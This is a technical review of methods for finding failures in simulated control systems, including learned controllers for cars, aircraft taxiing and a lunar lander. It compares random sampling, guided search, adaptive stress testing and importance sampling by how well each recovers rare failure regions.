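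CMA-ES found fewer failing settings than random sampling, but the ones it found were closer to normal operation. Failures occurred for six of the seven learned controllers. Across three runs on each of these six, random sampling found 496 failing settings out of 1,800, or 28%, and CMA-ES found 329, or 18%. For a learned controller that drives a car around a circle, the average distance from normal operation was between 0.18 and 0.28 with CMA-ES and between 0.40 and 0.45 with random sampling. The closer failures suit the study's goal, which was to find the smallest harmful change.

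The maps allow a rough estimate of recall. Each map divides the two parameters into a 20 × 20 grid and gives the lowest score the falsifier found in each cell. Random sampling found failures at about 33% of settings for the circling car, which suggests that around 131 of the 400 cells fail. CMA-ES found 4, 16 and 2 failing settings in its three runs. The 16 settings in its best run cover at most 16 cells, or about 12% of the failing cells. One hundred random settings would reach about 22% of the failing cells on average.

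Recall measured against such a map could be too high, because a falsifier produced the map. If that falsifier misses a failure, it marks an unsafe cell as safe. The outer search also uses a falsifier, so it may miss the same failure. Cells marked unsafe are more reliable, because the falsifier found a failing run in each one. Running a different falsifier on the cells marked safe would help reveal the missing failures.

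In the same study, guidance helped with a conventional cruise controller that failed in only a small part of the parameter range. Random sampling found one failing setting in three runs of 100, while CMA-ES found at least one in every run and five in total.

Guided search also needs a score that changes gradually as the system approaches failure. With the conventional controller for the cart and pole, the score was flat across most of the safe region and then dropped abruptly, so CMA-ES had little to guide it. The failures it found were about as far from normal operation as those found by random sampling. Zhang and colleagues saw abrupt changes more often with learned controllers than with conventional ones, though they say this observation needs further investigation. If it holds more widely, score-guided search may work less well on the controllers that most need testing.

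### Searches designed to cover the unsafe set

Some methods try to learn where the failures are instead of looking for the worst one. In *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle*, Nabhan and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on earlier runs, which reduced the number of simulations needed. They report "highly effective results" for a controller that makes one vehicle track another. Unlike the Pareto searches in the parking study, their search had the same target as their recall measure.

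Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, go further and estimate the whole unsafe set and its size. They want to find every failure, however mild. Their method works as follows:

1. It simulates several conditions in each box of the search space and fits a separate Gaussian process to each box.
2. It uses the model to calculate a cautious lower limit for the lowest score in the box and a cautious upper limit for the highest.
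3. If the lower limit is above zero, it labels the box safe. If the upper limit is below zero, it labels the box failing.
4. It divides the remaining boxes and repeats the process, and can relabel a box if later results contradict the first label.

Part-X is designed to move on from a region once it has modelled it well, even if the region contains the most severe failures, whereas an ordinary optimiser would keep returning there. Its separate models also help when the score changes abruptly between parts of the space.

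Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the space the method mislabels. For one box, with probability at least 1 − α, the share mislabelled is at most

(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n.

Here n is the number of simulations in the box and P is a probability from the fitted model. Even when P is 1, the most favourable case, up to 1.8% of the volume of a box with 1,000 simulations could be mislabelled at 95% confidence. If that box were the whole parking space, all of the 0.4% that failed under the strictest definition could be mislabelled without exceeding this limit. The proof also assumes that the settings of the Gaussian process are known and that the model passes a check against the first simulations. A wrong model gives wrong estimates, as it did for the gearbox requirement AT52.

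*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses the simulator's gradients to sample failures. It scores coverage by the distance from points on a grid to the nearest sampled disturbance. The grid covers the whole space of disturbances, so the score measures coverage of the input space instead of recall.

### Learning to generate failures

Delecki and colleagues' method, Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS), learns to generate disturbance sequences that lead to failure. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Training starts with ordinary disturbances and moves towards failure:

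1. The model generates sequences for a range of target scores, from the current threshold down to failure.
2. The simulator runs each sequence and calculates its actual score.
3. The method lowers the threshold so that a fixed share of the new sequences, 30% or 50% in the experiments, falls below it.
4. The model trains again on every sequence collected so far whose score is low enough.

Keeping the earlier sequences helps the model retain several kinds of failure. The model is also trained to reproduce the whole collection, while an optimiser is rewarded for finding the single best sequence.

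In the lunar lander example, noise in the position and angle readings can make the lander drift off the landing pad to either side. After training, 91% of the sequences from adaptive stress testing led to failure, but they covered only 3% of the reference failures. DiFS had a lower failure rate of 67% but covered 88% of the reference failures. A third method, which fits a mixture of two bell curves to the failures, produced no failures.

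These controllers are conventional, so the results may not carry over to learned ones. Building the reference set also took a lot of computation, since finding 1,000 lander failures required two billion random simulations, or about 520 days on a single processor core. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same measures to collisions caused by errors in a vehicle's observations.

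### How rare the failures are

The performance of random sampling depends mostly on the expected number of failures, which is the simulation budget multiplied by the probability of failure. In the parking study, 2,000 random simulations would find about 71 failures under the broadest definition, 12 under the middle one and 8 under the strictest. These were enough to spread across the unsafe set. For the lander, the probability of failure was about 5.6 in ten million, so 100,000 random simulations would have about a 5% chance of finding any failures, and recall would almost always be zero.

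The F-16 falls between these cases. About one disturbance sequence in 9,000 led to a crash, so 100,000 random simulations would find around 11 failures. Each neighbourhood used to measure coverage contains about 0.5% of the failure probability, so 11 random failures would cover about 5% of the reference set, compared with 98% for DiFS and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

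## Narrow regions of failure

A random search can find hundreds of failures and still miss a small unsafe region, because nearly all the failures it finds come from the large ones. Its chance of missing a region depends only on the region's size and the number of samples.

### The chance of missing a region

Suppose a region fills a share v of the search space, called its relative volume. One uniformly drawn sample misses the region with probability 1 − v, so n independent samples all miss it with probability

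(1 − v)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this probability must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − v) ≈ 3/v,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − v) is close to −v when v is small. A region that fills 1% of the space takes about 300 samples, and one that fills 0.01% takes about 30,000.

In the spike example, the starting states span a width of 6 and the widest island is 0.0071 wide, so its relative volume is about 0.12%. A search with 1,000 samples misses this island with probability 0.31. Finding the narrower islands takes far more samples.

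| Centre of the island | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.520 | 31% | 2,500 |
| 1.013 | 49% | 4,200 |
| 1.342 | 67% | 7,400 |
| 1.561 | 82% | 15,000 |
| 1.708 | 94% | 52,000 |

With 1,000 samples, the chance of missing all five islands is only about 0.08, but the chance of hitting all five is about 0.001. On average, the search finds 2.5 failures in the islands and 289 in the two outer intervals. An engineer who looked at a handful of the failures would probably see none from an island.

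By the same rule, if n random runs produce no failures of a given kind, the engineer can be 95% confident that such failures fill less than 3/n of the space. Bak and Tran's 150 million random encounters included none of the high-speed collisions that their backward analysis found, so such collisions probably make up less than about one in 50 million encounters.

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, give a similar example for a neural network outside a closed loop. A million random samples of the network's three inputs revealed no violation of its requirement. Their verification tool, which splits the input space into boxes until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, found that 0.00012% of the space violated the requirement. A million samples would hit a region of that size 1.2 times on average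 and miss it about 30% of the time. A 95% chance of a hit would require about 2.5 million samples.

A region's shape doesn't affect the chance that random samples hit it, but a grid can easily miss a region that is thin in one direction. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three common patterns of failing inputs in ordinary software: blocks, narrow strips and scattered points. In a unit square, a block with sides of 0.1 and a full-height strip 0.01 wide each fill 1% of the area, so 100 random samples have a 63% chance of hitting the block and the same chance of hitting the strip.

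Random sampling needs far more samples to find a region that is narrow in several variables than one that is narrow in a single variable. A region that covers 5% of one variable's range and the full range of the others takes about 60 samples to find, while one that covers 5% of the range in each of three variables takes about 24,000.

### Why a guided search may do no better

A guided search could improve on these odds if the robustness score fell steadily towards the island, but in the spike example it doesn't. From most starting states between −2 and 2, the run moves towards zero, so the margin is smallest at the start and the score is 3 − |x₀|. This score falls as the starting state moves away from zero, which leads an optimiser towards the outer intervals.

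The spike near 0.52 changes the score only in a zone from about 0.511 to 0.529. The score is 2.50 at a starting state of 0.50 and 2.46 at 0.54, and neither value indicates that it drops to −5.38 in between. An optimiser has to land in the zone before the score can guide it, and the zone is only about 2.6 times as wide as the island. Guidance therefore reduces the number of random starting points needed from about 2,500 to about 1,000, but each start then needs further simulations to follow the score downhill.

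An optimiser may abandon the island even after finding it. The lowest score in the outer intervals is −6.59, a worse failure than any in the island. An evolutionary search that keeps only the lowest-scoring conditions will therefore tend to replace the island's failures with failures from the outer intervals. A search that spreads outwards from its discoveries can also miss islands, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues' search missed two islands of accepted J-turns.

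In other systems, the score is completely flat where a search most needs guidance. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) illustrates this with a toy model of four sine waves, which fails only when all four reach 0.99 at the same moment. The score at each moment is the largest of the four margins:

max over i of (0.99 − xᵢ).

The score is 0.99 whether three waves are at 1 and the fourth is at 0, or only one wave is at 1 and the other three are at 0, although the first case is much closer to failure. The score therefore doesn't change when the search brings a second or third wave to its peak. To fix this, the paper splits the requirement into two pairs of waves, so that progress on either pair becomes visible.

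Another remedy is to stop following the score. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) presents a falsifier that tries to produce outputs unlike those it has already produced. It falsified some requirements that were difficult for other methods, and performed well overall. Low scores don't draw this kind of search back to a large failure region, but it can still miss a small, isolated one if the outputs around it look ordinary.

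For a controller that uses a camera, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the vision network's errors are a poor guide to failures of the closed loop. In their taxiing system, the aircraft recovered from some states with large errors, while some states with small errors led it off the runway. They also trained five versions of the network and looked for states where the versions disagreed, but in some failing states all five agreed on a wrong answer. They tested these signals as ways to detect failures, but a search guided by them would have the same blind spots.

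Guidance still helps find the first failure in many problems. In Xie and colleagues' 16 problems with learned controllers, random sampling never did best, and their own guided method did best in 13. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) shows how much the choice of search matters. It tested four guided searches on controllers that had passed 100 random simulations, which suggests that failures filled less than about 3% of the space. On a cruise controller trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3, one search found a failure in 25 of 30 trials, CMA-ES did so in 16, and the other two found none. On a cruise controller trained with another algorithm, DDPG, CMA-ES found none, although two of the other searches each found one failure in 30 trials.

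### Sharp changes and misread images

A state can fail while its neighbours are safe only if the closed loop behaves very differently there. In a learned controller, two likely causes are a sharp change in the network's output and a visual cue that the network misreads from certain positions.

Zhang and colleagues' robustness maps give some evidence that the score can change sharply. For a cruise controller trained by reinforcement learning, it dropped abruptly at one value of the lead car's maximum acceleration. For a learned water-tank controller, it switched suddenly from positive to negative near one inflow rate, and for the learned cart-and-pole controller, it fluctuated across the map.

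However, a sudden drop at the edge of a large failure region doesn't create an island. Each cell covers 0.25% of the map, so an island as large as the widest one in the spike example could fit inside a single cell. The local fluctuations look more like islands, but some of them may come from the falsifier that produced the maps.

A controller that chooses among a few fixed commands has to jump from one to another. The collision-avoidance networks that Bak and Tran tested have five commands: no turn, or a turn to either side at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A tiny change in the other aircraft's position can switch the command. The previous command also determines which network runs next, so one switch can change the rest of the encounter. This makes isolated regions of failure plausible, but the collisions Bak and Tran found don't show that a switch between commands separated failing states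 from safe ones.

The evidence for misread images is stronger, because researchers have changed the suspected cue and watched the behaviour change. Chakraborty and Bansal found states from which their camera-guided office robot drove into a wall when it only needed to continue straight down a hallway. When they recoloured the wall to match a different one, the network chose a point on the open floor instead. The robot also drove into a glass door through which it could see the floor. These tests show what the network misread but not how much of the state space was affected. The same paper's study of a taxiing aircraft provides both kinds of evidence.

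### The aircraft-taxiing study

The aircraft, a simulated Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a turn rate:

u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ).

A run fails if the aircraft gets 10 metres from the centreline, which takes it off the runway.

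Chakraborty and Bansal computed the backward reachable tube on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states. The grid covered 11 metres on either side of the centreline, a 150-metre stretch of the runway and headings up to 28 degrees to either side. At each grid point, a flight simulator produced the camera image and the network's estimates determined the turn rate. They then used the level-set method to calculate which states led off the runway.

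To separate vision failures from other failures, they repeated the calculation for an ideal aircraft that always knew its position and heading. Some states near the runway's edge still led to failure. With the real network, many more states did, mainly those where the aircraft was near an edge and pointing away from the centreline, because little of the runway was in view. The network also failed more often on the right side of the runway, where the wing-mounted camera had a narrower view.

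At 110 metres along the runway, the tube was unusually large for aircraft that started to the right of the centreline with a negative heading. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and saw from the images that the network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. The controller steered towards the marking until the aircraft left the runway.

They tested this explanation by covering the marking with a patch the colour of the runway. From the same starting state, the aircraft then taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was hard to see. When they changed only the marking's brightness in the night images, the error in the estimated position fell as the marking got darker. The patch test is the most convincing because removing the suspected cause corrected the behaviour of the whole closed loop.

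Darkness also caused failures. Starting near the left edge, 190 metres along the runway, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but failed at night because the centreline wasn't clearly visible to the network. A test at only one time of day would have missed one of these two failures.

### How rare the marking failure was

A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the marking failure. If the starting states were drawn independently and uniformly, the failure filled about 1/145 of the space, or 0.7%, because the average wait is the reciprocal of that fraction. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 430 simulations. These figures are rough because the standard deviation of the wait is about as large as its mean, so even an average over ten searches would have a standard error of about 46 simulations.

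A box that filled 0.7% of the space could be about 4 metres wide and 29 metres long and span 11 degrees of heading. Its relative volume is nearly six times that of the widest island in the spike example. At the paper's six seconds per simulation, the 430 runs would take about 43 minutes, while computing the tube takes 6.5 hours. In 6.5 hours, random sampling could run 3,900 simulations, enough for a 95% chance of hitting any given region larger than about 0.08% of the space. The tube's advantage is that it maps the whole unsafe set and finds regions smaller than that.

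With a random search, recognising the marking failure may be harder than hitting it. In later work, Chakraborty and colleagues put the share of failing states at 25.75%. If a similar share failed here, a random search would produce about 37 failures for each one caused by the marking. In the tube, the marking failure stood out as a bulge that appeared in one part of the runway and shrank at night. The bulge may have been connected to the failures at the runway's edge. If so, the share of regions hit would count the marking failure as found as soon as the search hit any of those edge failures, and only a count of causes would show it separately.

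*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes an earlier search for failures in a controller for the same task. That search varied the time of day, clouds and rain as well as the aircraft's starting position and heading. It required the aircraft to reach the centreline within 10 seconds, and failures were easy to find. But the search covered 2,000 metres of runway instead of 150, and widening a test can make a particular failure much harder to find. If a failure like the one at the marking affected only one 150-metre stretch, its share of the search space would drop from about 0.7% to 0.05%, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 5,800 simulations.

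The tube is approximate because it depends on interpolation between grid points and can miss details smaller than the grid spacing of 0.22 metres, 1.5 metres and 0.56 degrees. The individual simulations confirm the marking failure but not the tube's size or shape. Checking those would require simulations from many states on both sides of its boundary. Chakraborty and colleagues say that simulating from every state would take about 70 days for 10⁶ runs, which suggests that the figure of 10⁵ runs in the earlier paper's 67.5-day estimate was a mistake.

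### Later work on the taxiing controller

Chakraborty and colleagues later replaced the grid with a learned value function, analysed five runways, and found the marking failure again. Cloud cover made little difference because the controller averages nearby pixels before the network receives the image, which removes much of the variation in colour. The analysis took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 for a grid covering the same variables.

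They then used the tube to train a failure detector, a network that takes one camera image and predicts whether the aircraft will leave the runway. The training images came from three runways in the morning and at night, and the test images came from all five runways in the evening. After calibration, the detector flagged 99.2% of the failing images on average. This recall is measured against the approximate tube, so any failure the tube missed counts as safe in both training and testing. The detector did poorly on failures caused by yellow lines on one test runway, because none of the training runways had them.

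When the detector flagged an image, a fallback controller kept slowing the aircraft slightly until the images looked safe again. This reduced the share of failing states from 25.75% to 14.83%. In a separate experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the original vision network on images from failing states, which shrank the tube by 20%. But on a runway that wasn't used for the retraining, some states that had been safe became unsafe, and the aircraft still failed where another runway merged from the right.

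## Rare sequences of disturbances

A grid can cover an aircraft's starting position and heading, but not every sequence of disturbances that might follow. Three possible disturbance values at each of 20 steps give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sequences for each initial state. Simulating all the sequences for one initial state would take 40 days at one millisecond each, and every extra step would triple the time.

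Whether a run fails can depend on the order of the disturbances as well as their size. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) reports such a failure in a neural network that steers a falling point around an obstacle. The point drops one unit per step, the network can move it up to 1.2 units left or right, and the sensor can misreport its horizontal position by up to one unit. Near the middle, a small sensor error can make the network choose the wrong side. If the errors keep reversing the network's choice, the point stays in the middle until it can no longer clear the obstacle.

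Independent random errors are unlikely to follow this pattern. The falsifier S-TaLiRo ran 1,000 iterations in 96 minutes and found no failure of this network. Yang and Ozay's method, which works backwards from the obstacle, took 21 seconds. They say the comparison is unfair, because their method uses a model of how the point moves and S-TaLiRo doesn't.

### Counting failing sequences backwards

An exact answer is still possible if the closed loop has finitely many states and the disturbance takes finitely many values. Many sequences lead to the same state and have the same possible futures from there, so one calculation covers them all.

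Let f(x, w) be the next state when the controller acts in state x and disturbance w occurs, and let p(w | x) be the probability of that disturbance. Three quantities describe what can happen from x with k steps left:

- Aₖ(x) is 1 if any sequence leads to failure, and 0 if none does.
- Nₖ(x) is the number of sequences that lead to failure.
- Pₖ(x) is their total probability.

In a forbidden state the run has already failed, so A and P are 1, and N is mᵏ, where m is the number of disturbance values. In any other state, all three are zero when no steps are left. Otherwise,

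Aₖ(x) = max over w of Aₖ₋₁(f(x, w))

Nₖ(x) = sum over w of Nₖ₋₁(f(x, w))

Pₖ(x) = sum over w of p(w | x) Pₖ₋₁(f(x, w)).

In Yang and Ozay's set version of the first recursion, a state belongs to the next set if some disturbance takes it into the current one. Replacing the sum in the third recursion with a maximum gives the probability of the most likely path to failure, the path that adaptive stress testing looks for.

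The recursions require the next state to depend only on the current state and disturbance. Yang and Ozay show with a six-state example that working backwards can fail when the controller has memory, because the controller may give different commands in the same state. Adding the memory to the state solves this, but a recurrent network's memory can make the table far too large. Sensor errors are easier to include because they can be treated as part of w.

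### The gust example

As an illustration without a learned controller, suppose an aircraft flies for 20 steps, a gust hits it with probability 0.1 at each step, and it fails after six gusts in a row. The only state needed is the current number of consecutive gusts, from zero to six.

With two steps left and five gusts in a row so far, a gust on the next step causes failure whatever happens on the last step, so two of the four remaining sequences fail, with a total probability of 0.1. With four gusts in a row instead of five, only one sequence fails, with a probability of 0.01.

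Working back to the start gives 128,257 failing sequences out of 1,048,576, with a total probability of 1.36 × 10⁻⁵. Each recursion needs 240 table look-ups, one for each combination of the six states that haven't failed, two disturbance values and 20 steps.

| Gusts in the sequence | Failing sequences | Share of failing sequences | Share of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.012% | 25% |
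| 7 | 196 | 0.15% | 37% |
| 8 | 1,183 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 9 | 4,368 | 3.4% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 122,495 | 95.5% | 3.5% |

The 15 most likely failing sequences each have six consecutive gusts and no others. They are a tiny share of the failing sequences but account for a quarter of the failure probability. Most failing sequences contain at least ten gusts, which would almost never happen in operation.

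The results of a random search therefore depend heavily on how it draws its sequences. If it draws every sequence with equal probability, about one run in eight fails, but it needs about 70,000 runs on average to find one of the 15 most likely failures. If it draws gusts at their real rate, it needs about 74,000 runs on average to find its first failure, but that failure has a 25% chance of being one of those 15.

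From these totals, we get exact denominators for unweighted and probability-weighted recall without listing every failing sequence or setting a radius around each one.

### What is lost on continuous states

When states and disturbances vary continuously, the recursion that checks whether any sequence causes failure usually gives only a bound. Yang and Ozay's method represents sets of states as polyhedra. At each backward step, it queries the controller at one chosen observation and keeps the states that could produce that observation and lead to failure. This gives an inner bound, so the method can prove that a failing sequence exists but cannot rule one out.

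The method can also miss failures that exist. Yang and Ozay tried it on 18 randomly generated problems with conventional controllers. It found a failing run from the intended starting region in 11 problems, while in the other seven the failing run started elsewhere. They also ran ten random simulations from each failing run's starting state, and in 15 of the 18 problems none of the ten failed. But ten safe runs are weak evidence that failures are rare, since they are consistent with a failure probability as high as 26%.

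When states are continuous, the volume of the failing region has to replace the count, and that volume depends on the range allowed for each disturbance.

The failure probability is still well defined, but computing it on a grid can introduce large errors. Suppose a state starts five units from failure and drifts 0.1 units towards it at each step. After 20 steps it has moved only two units, so it does not fail. On a grid with a spacing of one unit, linear interpolation treats each step as a 10% chance of moving a whole unit. The recursion therefore gives a failure probability of 4.3%, when the true value is zero. Errors of this kind could easily be much larger than a true probability of one in 100,000.

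Some sequences of disturbances would make any controller fail. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) give the example of a slow car that cuts in just ahead of a fast one. They use backward sets to separate such cases from those where a better controller could avoid failure. For a learned controller, it would be useful to report recall for the avoidable failures separately, since retraining could fix only those.

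The calculation is conservative when the unsafe set consists of several polyhedra. It works backwards from each polyhedron separately, so it can miss a state from which every control action leads to failure if different actions lead to different polyhedra. It may therefore treat some unavoidable failures as avoidable.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator, so it can search systems that are far too large for a table. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They searched for the most likely path to a near mid-air collision, because engineers learn little from a collision that is possible but extremely improbable.

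They treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Here the agent is an adversary and its actions are the disturbances:

1. The adversary observes the simulator's state and chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a manoeuvre by another aircraft.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, the system under test responds, and the simulation advances one step.
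3. The simulator returns the probability density of that disturbance and reports whether the run has failed.
4. The adversary receives a reward, and the process repeats until the run fails or reaches its time limit.
5. A learning algorithm uses the rewards from many runs to choose better disturbances.

The reward has three cases:

- before the end of the run: log p(w | x)
- at the end, if the run failed: a fixed bonus R
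- at the end, if the run was safe: −d, where d measures how far the run was from failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failing runs, the most likely one has the highest total reward. If the bonus is large enough, any failure scores higher than any safe run. All failures earn the same bonus, however severe they are, so once the search has found one, only a more likely failure can improve its score.

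The gust example shows how badly chosen rewards can mislead the search. Let d be six minus the length of the longest streak of gusts, and suppose every run lasts all 20 steps. A run with no gusts has a total reward of −8.1. A run with five gusts in a row is much closer to failure but has a total reward of −14.1, because each gust lowers the log probability by 2.2 and reduces d by only one. The adversary would learn to avoid gusts unless it happened to reach a failure. Even then, the bonus for failure would have to exceed 7.2 for the most likely failure to score better than a run with no gusts.

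*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a car approaching a pedestrian without rewarding the search for bringing the two closer together. Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising states and returns to them to explore further, found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods could not.

### Tree search and random seeds

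Lee and colleagues could not observe or set the internal state of the ACAS X software, so their tree search controls the simulator's random seeds instead. A seed is a number that determines what a random-number generator produces. Replaying the same seeds from the start reproduces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point.

Each pass of the search has three stages. It first follows the existing tree, choosing at each point the seed with the highest value of

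Q + c √(log n / nₛ).

Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, n is the number of visits to that point in the tree, and nₛ is how many times the search has chosen that seed there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. When the search reaches a new point, it adds that point to the tree, then completes the run with random seeds. It uses the run's total reward to update the averages along the path, and it records the best run so far.

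There are far too many seeds to try them all at any point, so the search adds a new branch only when the number of branches there is below a limit that grows slowly with the number of visits. New seeds produce disturbances only as often as they occur in normal operation, so in the gust example one new branch in ten would be a gust. The search helps by returning to the branches that lead to higher rewards.

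*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the tree with a neural network, found failures that were more probable and found them more efficiently.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that searches for runs in which a new system fails but an older one doesn't. On a small system, the recursions could count those runs if each state in the table described both systems together.

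### Why finding the likeliest failure gives low recall

In the gust example, a perfect search for the likeliest failure would return one of the 15 sequences with only six gusts. That sequence accounts for 0.0008% of the failing sequences and 1.7% of the failure probability. The search's recall would be low even though the algorithm had worked as intended.

These shares depend on whether a run stops at failure, as it does in Lee and colleagues' simulator. If it does, the most likely path to failure is a gust in each of the first six steps, which has a probability of one in a million. This path accounts for 7.4% of the failure probability and corresponds to 16,384 full-length sequences, or 12.8% of those that fail. Anyone reporting recall should therefore state how they treat the steps after a failure.

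In longer sequences, the most likely failure may look very different from a typical one. Delecki and colleagues' lunar lander test has 400 independent, normally distributed sensor errors. The most likely sequence is all zeros, but a typical sequence is about 20 standard deviations away from it. The most likely failing sequence is the one closest to all zeros, so it would usually contain much less noise than failures that occur in practice.

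No one appears to have published a recall figure for adaptive stress testing against an exactly computed set of failing sequences. The closest figures are Delecki and colleagues' coverage scores of 3% for the lander and 0.2% for the F-16, which were measured against sampled failures. Those scores exclude any failures found during training, so recall calculated from the full log might be higher.

The F-16 score also shows that a search can have low coverage without missing a separate kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues looked for clusters in the disturbances that caused failures and found them for the lander and a pendulum, but not for the F-16. The low F-16 score may therefore mean that adaptive stress testing found only a narrow part of a single broad group. Its failure rate also varied greatly between random seeds, so some of its training runs may have been unsuccessful.

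### Restarts, diversity rewards and sampling

Restarting the search is the simplest way to find more failures. In the gust example, if each of the 15 most likely sequences were equally likely to be the result, 15 perfect searches would find about ten of them. No number of perfect searches would find any others, because every search has the same goal. Restarts work best when several kinds of failure are almost equally likely, or when the search often gets stuck before it reaches the most likely one.

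A diversity reward penalises failures similar to those already found. In the simplest version, the search excludes every sequence it has found and looks for the next most likely failure. In the gust example, it would need to find about 2,900 sequences, or 2.3% of the failing set, to account for 90% of the failure probability.

The measure of similarity matters as much as the reward. Six gusts at steps 1 to 6 and six gusts at steps 7 to 12 differ at 12 of the 20 steps, but they cause the same failure. A reward based on the number of differing steps would lead the search to keep moving the same gusts to different steps. Comparing the aircraft's movements or the causes of failure would avoid this, but an engineer still has to decide which differences matter.

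Sampling from the distribution of failures aims to produce each failing sequence as often as it would occur among real failures. On a finite system, the probabilities from the third recursion make this possible exactly. With k steps left in state x, the sampler chooses disturbance w with probability

p(w | x) Pₖ₋₁(f(x, w)) / Pₖ(x).

In the gust example, this raises the probability of a gust on the first step from 10% to 16%. If only six steps remain and the previous step had no gust, the probability of a gust is 100%, because failure then requires a gust on every remaining step. One thousand draws would contain about 540 different failing sequences, which account for 61% of the failure probability but only 0.4% of the failing set.

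On larger systems, the sampler has to learn this distribution from simulations. Corso and colleagues point out that this requires many examples of failure, which are hard to find. Methods therefore often start with less severe outcomes and move towards failure in stages, as Delecki and colleagues' diffusion model does. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also treats failure prediction as a sampling problem, partly to avoid getting stuck in local minima.

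### Importance sampling that misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling estimates the total probability of failure without simulating huge numbers of safe runs. It draws n sequences from a proposal distribution q, which produces failures more often than the operating distribution p, then weights each failure to correct for this:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum over failing samples of p(x)/q(x).

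If q can produce every failing sequence, the estimate is right on average over many repetitions. But if q almost never produces one kind of failure, a single estimate can be far too low, with no warning.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a single, normally distributed disturbance that causes failure at both extremes. Suppose the disturbance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails above 3 or below −2. The true failure probability is 2.4%. If the engineer has found only the upper region and centres the proposal on 3, the estimate will almost always be close to 0.135%, the probability of that region alone.

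The usual check, the estimated standard error, would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 samples, it would be about 2% of the estimate, and there would be a 99.7% chance that no sample fell below −2. If one did, its weight would be at least 36,000, which would push the estimated probability above 3. The method is right on average only because these rare, very high estimates balance the usual low ones.

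If a falsifier misses a kind of failure, its estimate therefore approaches the total probability of the kinds it found. Dividing that estimate by the true probability of failure gives the weighted recall, about 6% here. This works only if the estimate has converged, because random error can also make it too high or too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, measured the effect on a toy problem with two variables and two main ways to fail. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its proposal distribution to the samples closest to failure, underestimated the failure probability by about 50% when the proposal was a single bell curve, while its apparent error was below 5% in nearly every setting. It did well when the proposal had two bell curves. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which moves a group of samples towards failure in stages,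 underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%.

Arief, Huang and colleagues also tested a conventional car-following controller with sequences of 15 random actions by the car ahead. The true crash probability was unknown, but the single bell curve and multilevel splitting both gave lower estimates than more flexible methods. They take this as evidence that the two methods underestimated the probability. When a system is too large to have a reference set, such disagreement between methods may be the only sign that one of them has missed something.

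Later work found the same problem in longer sequences. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a pendulum with a rule-based controller and random torques over 20 steps. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, close to the 50% expected from missing one of two equally likely kinds of failure. Estimates from a method based on reinforcement learning were 91% too low on both an aircraft collision-avoidance system and the F-16.

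Their own method trains a neural network to choose a distribution for the next disturbance from the current state. The training objective heavily penalises the network for giving little probability to sequences that cause failure, which discourages it from leaving out a whole group of them. On the pendulum, the method's estimates of the failure probability averaged 4% below the reference value. This difference is within the reference value's standard error of about 7%, which is that large because the ten million random runs used to calculate it contained only about 200 failures.

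Another approach is to compute an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. Arief, Huang and colleagues train a classifier to predict which conditions fail, then adjust it until its predicted failure region is certain to contain the true one. This guarantee requires that making a failing condition more extreme never makes it safe. The gust example has a similar property, since adding a gust to a failing sequence can't prevent the failure. The one-variable spike example doesn't, because a run from 0.52 fails while a run from 1.5 is safe, so the method could miss islands like the one at 0.52.

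A simpler precaution is to draw some of the samples from the operating distribution. If 10% of them are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. In the example with failures above 3 and below −2, 1,000 of the 10,000 samples would be ordinary draws, and about 23 of those would fall in the missed region. But if a kind of failure has a probability of one in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 ordinary draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

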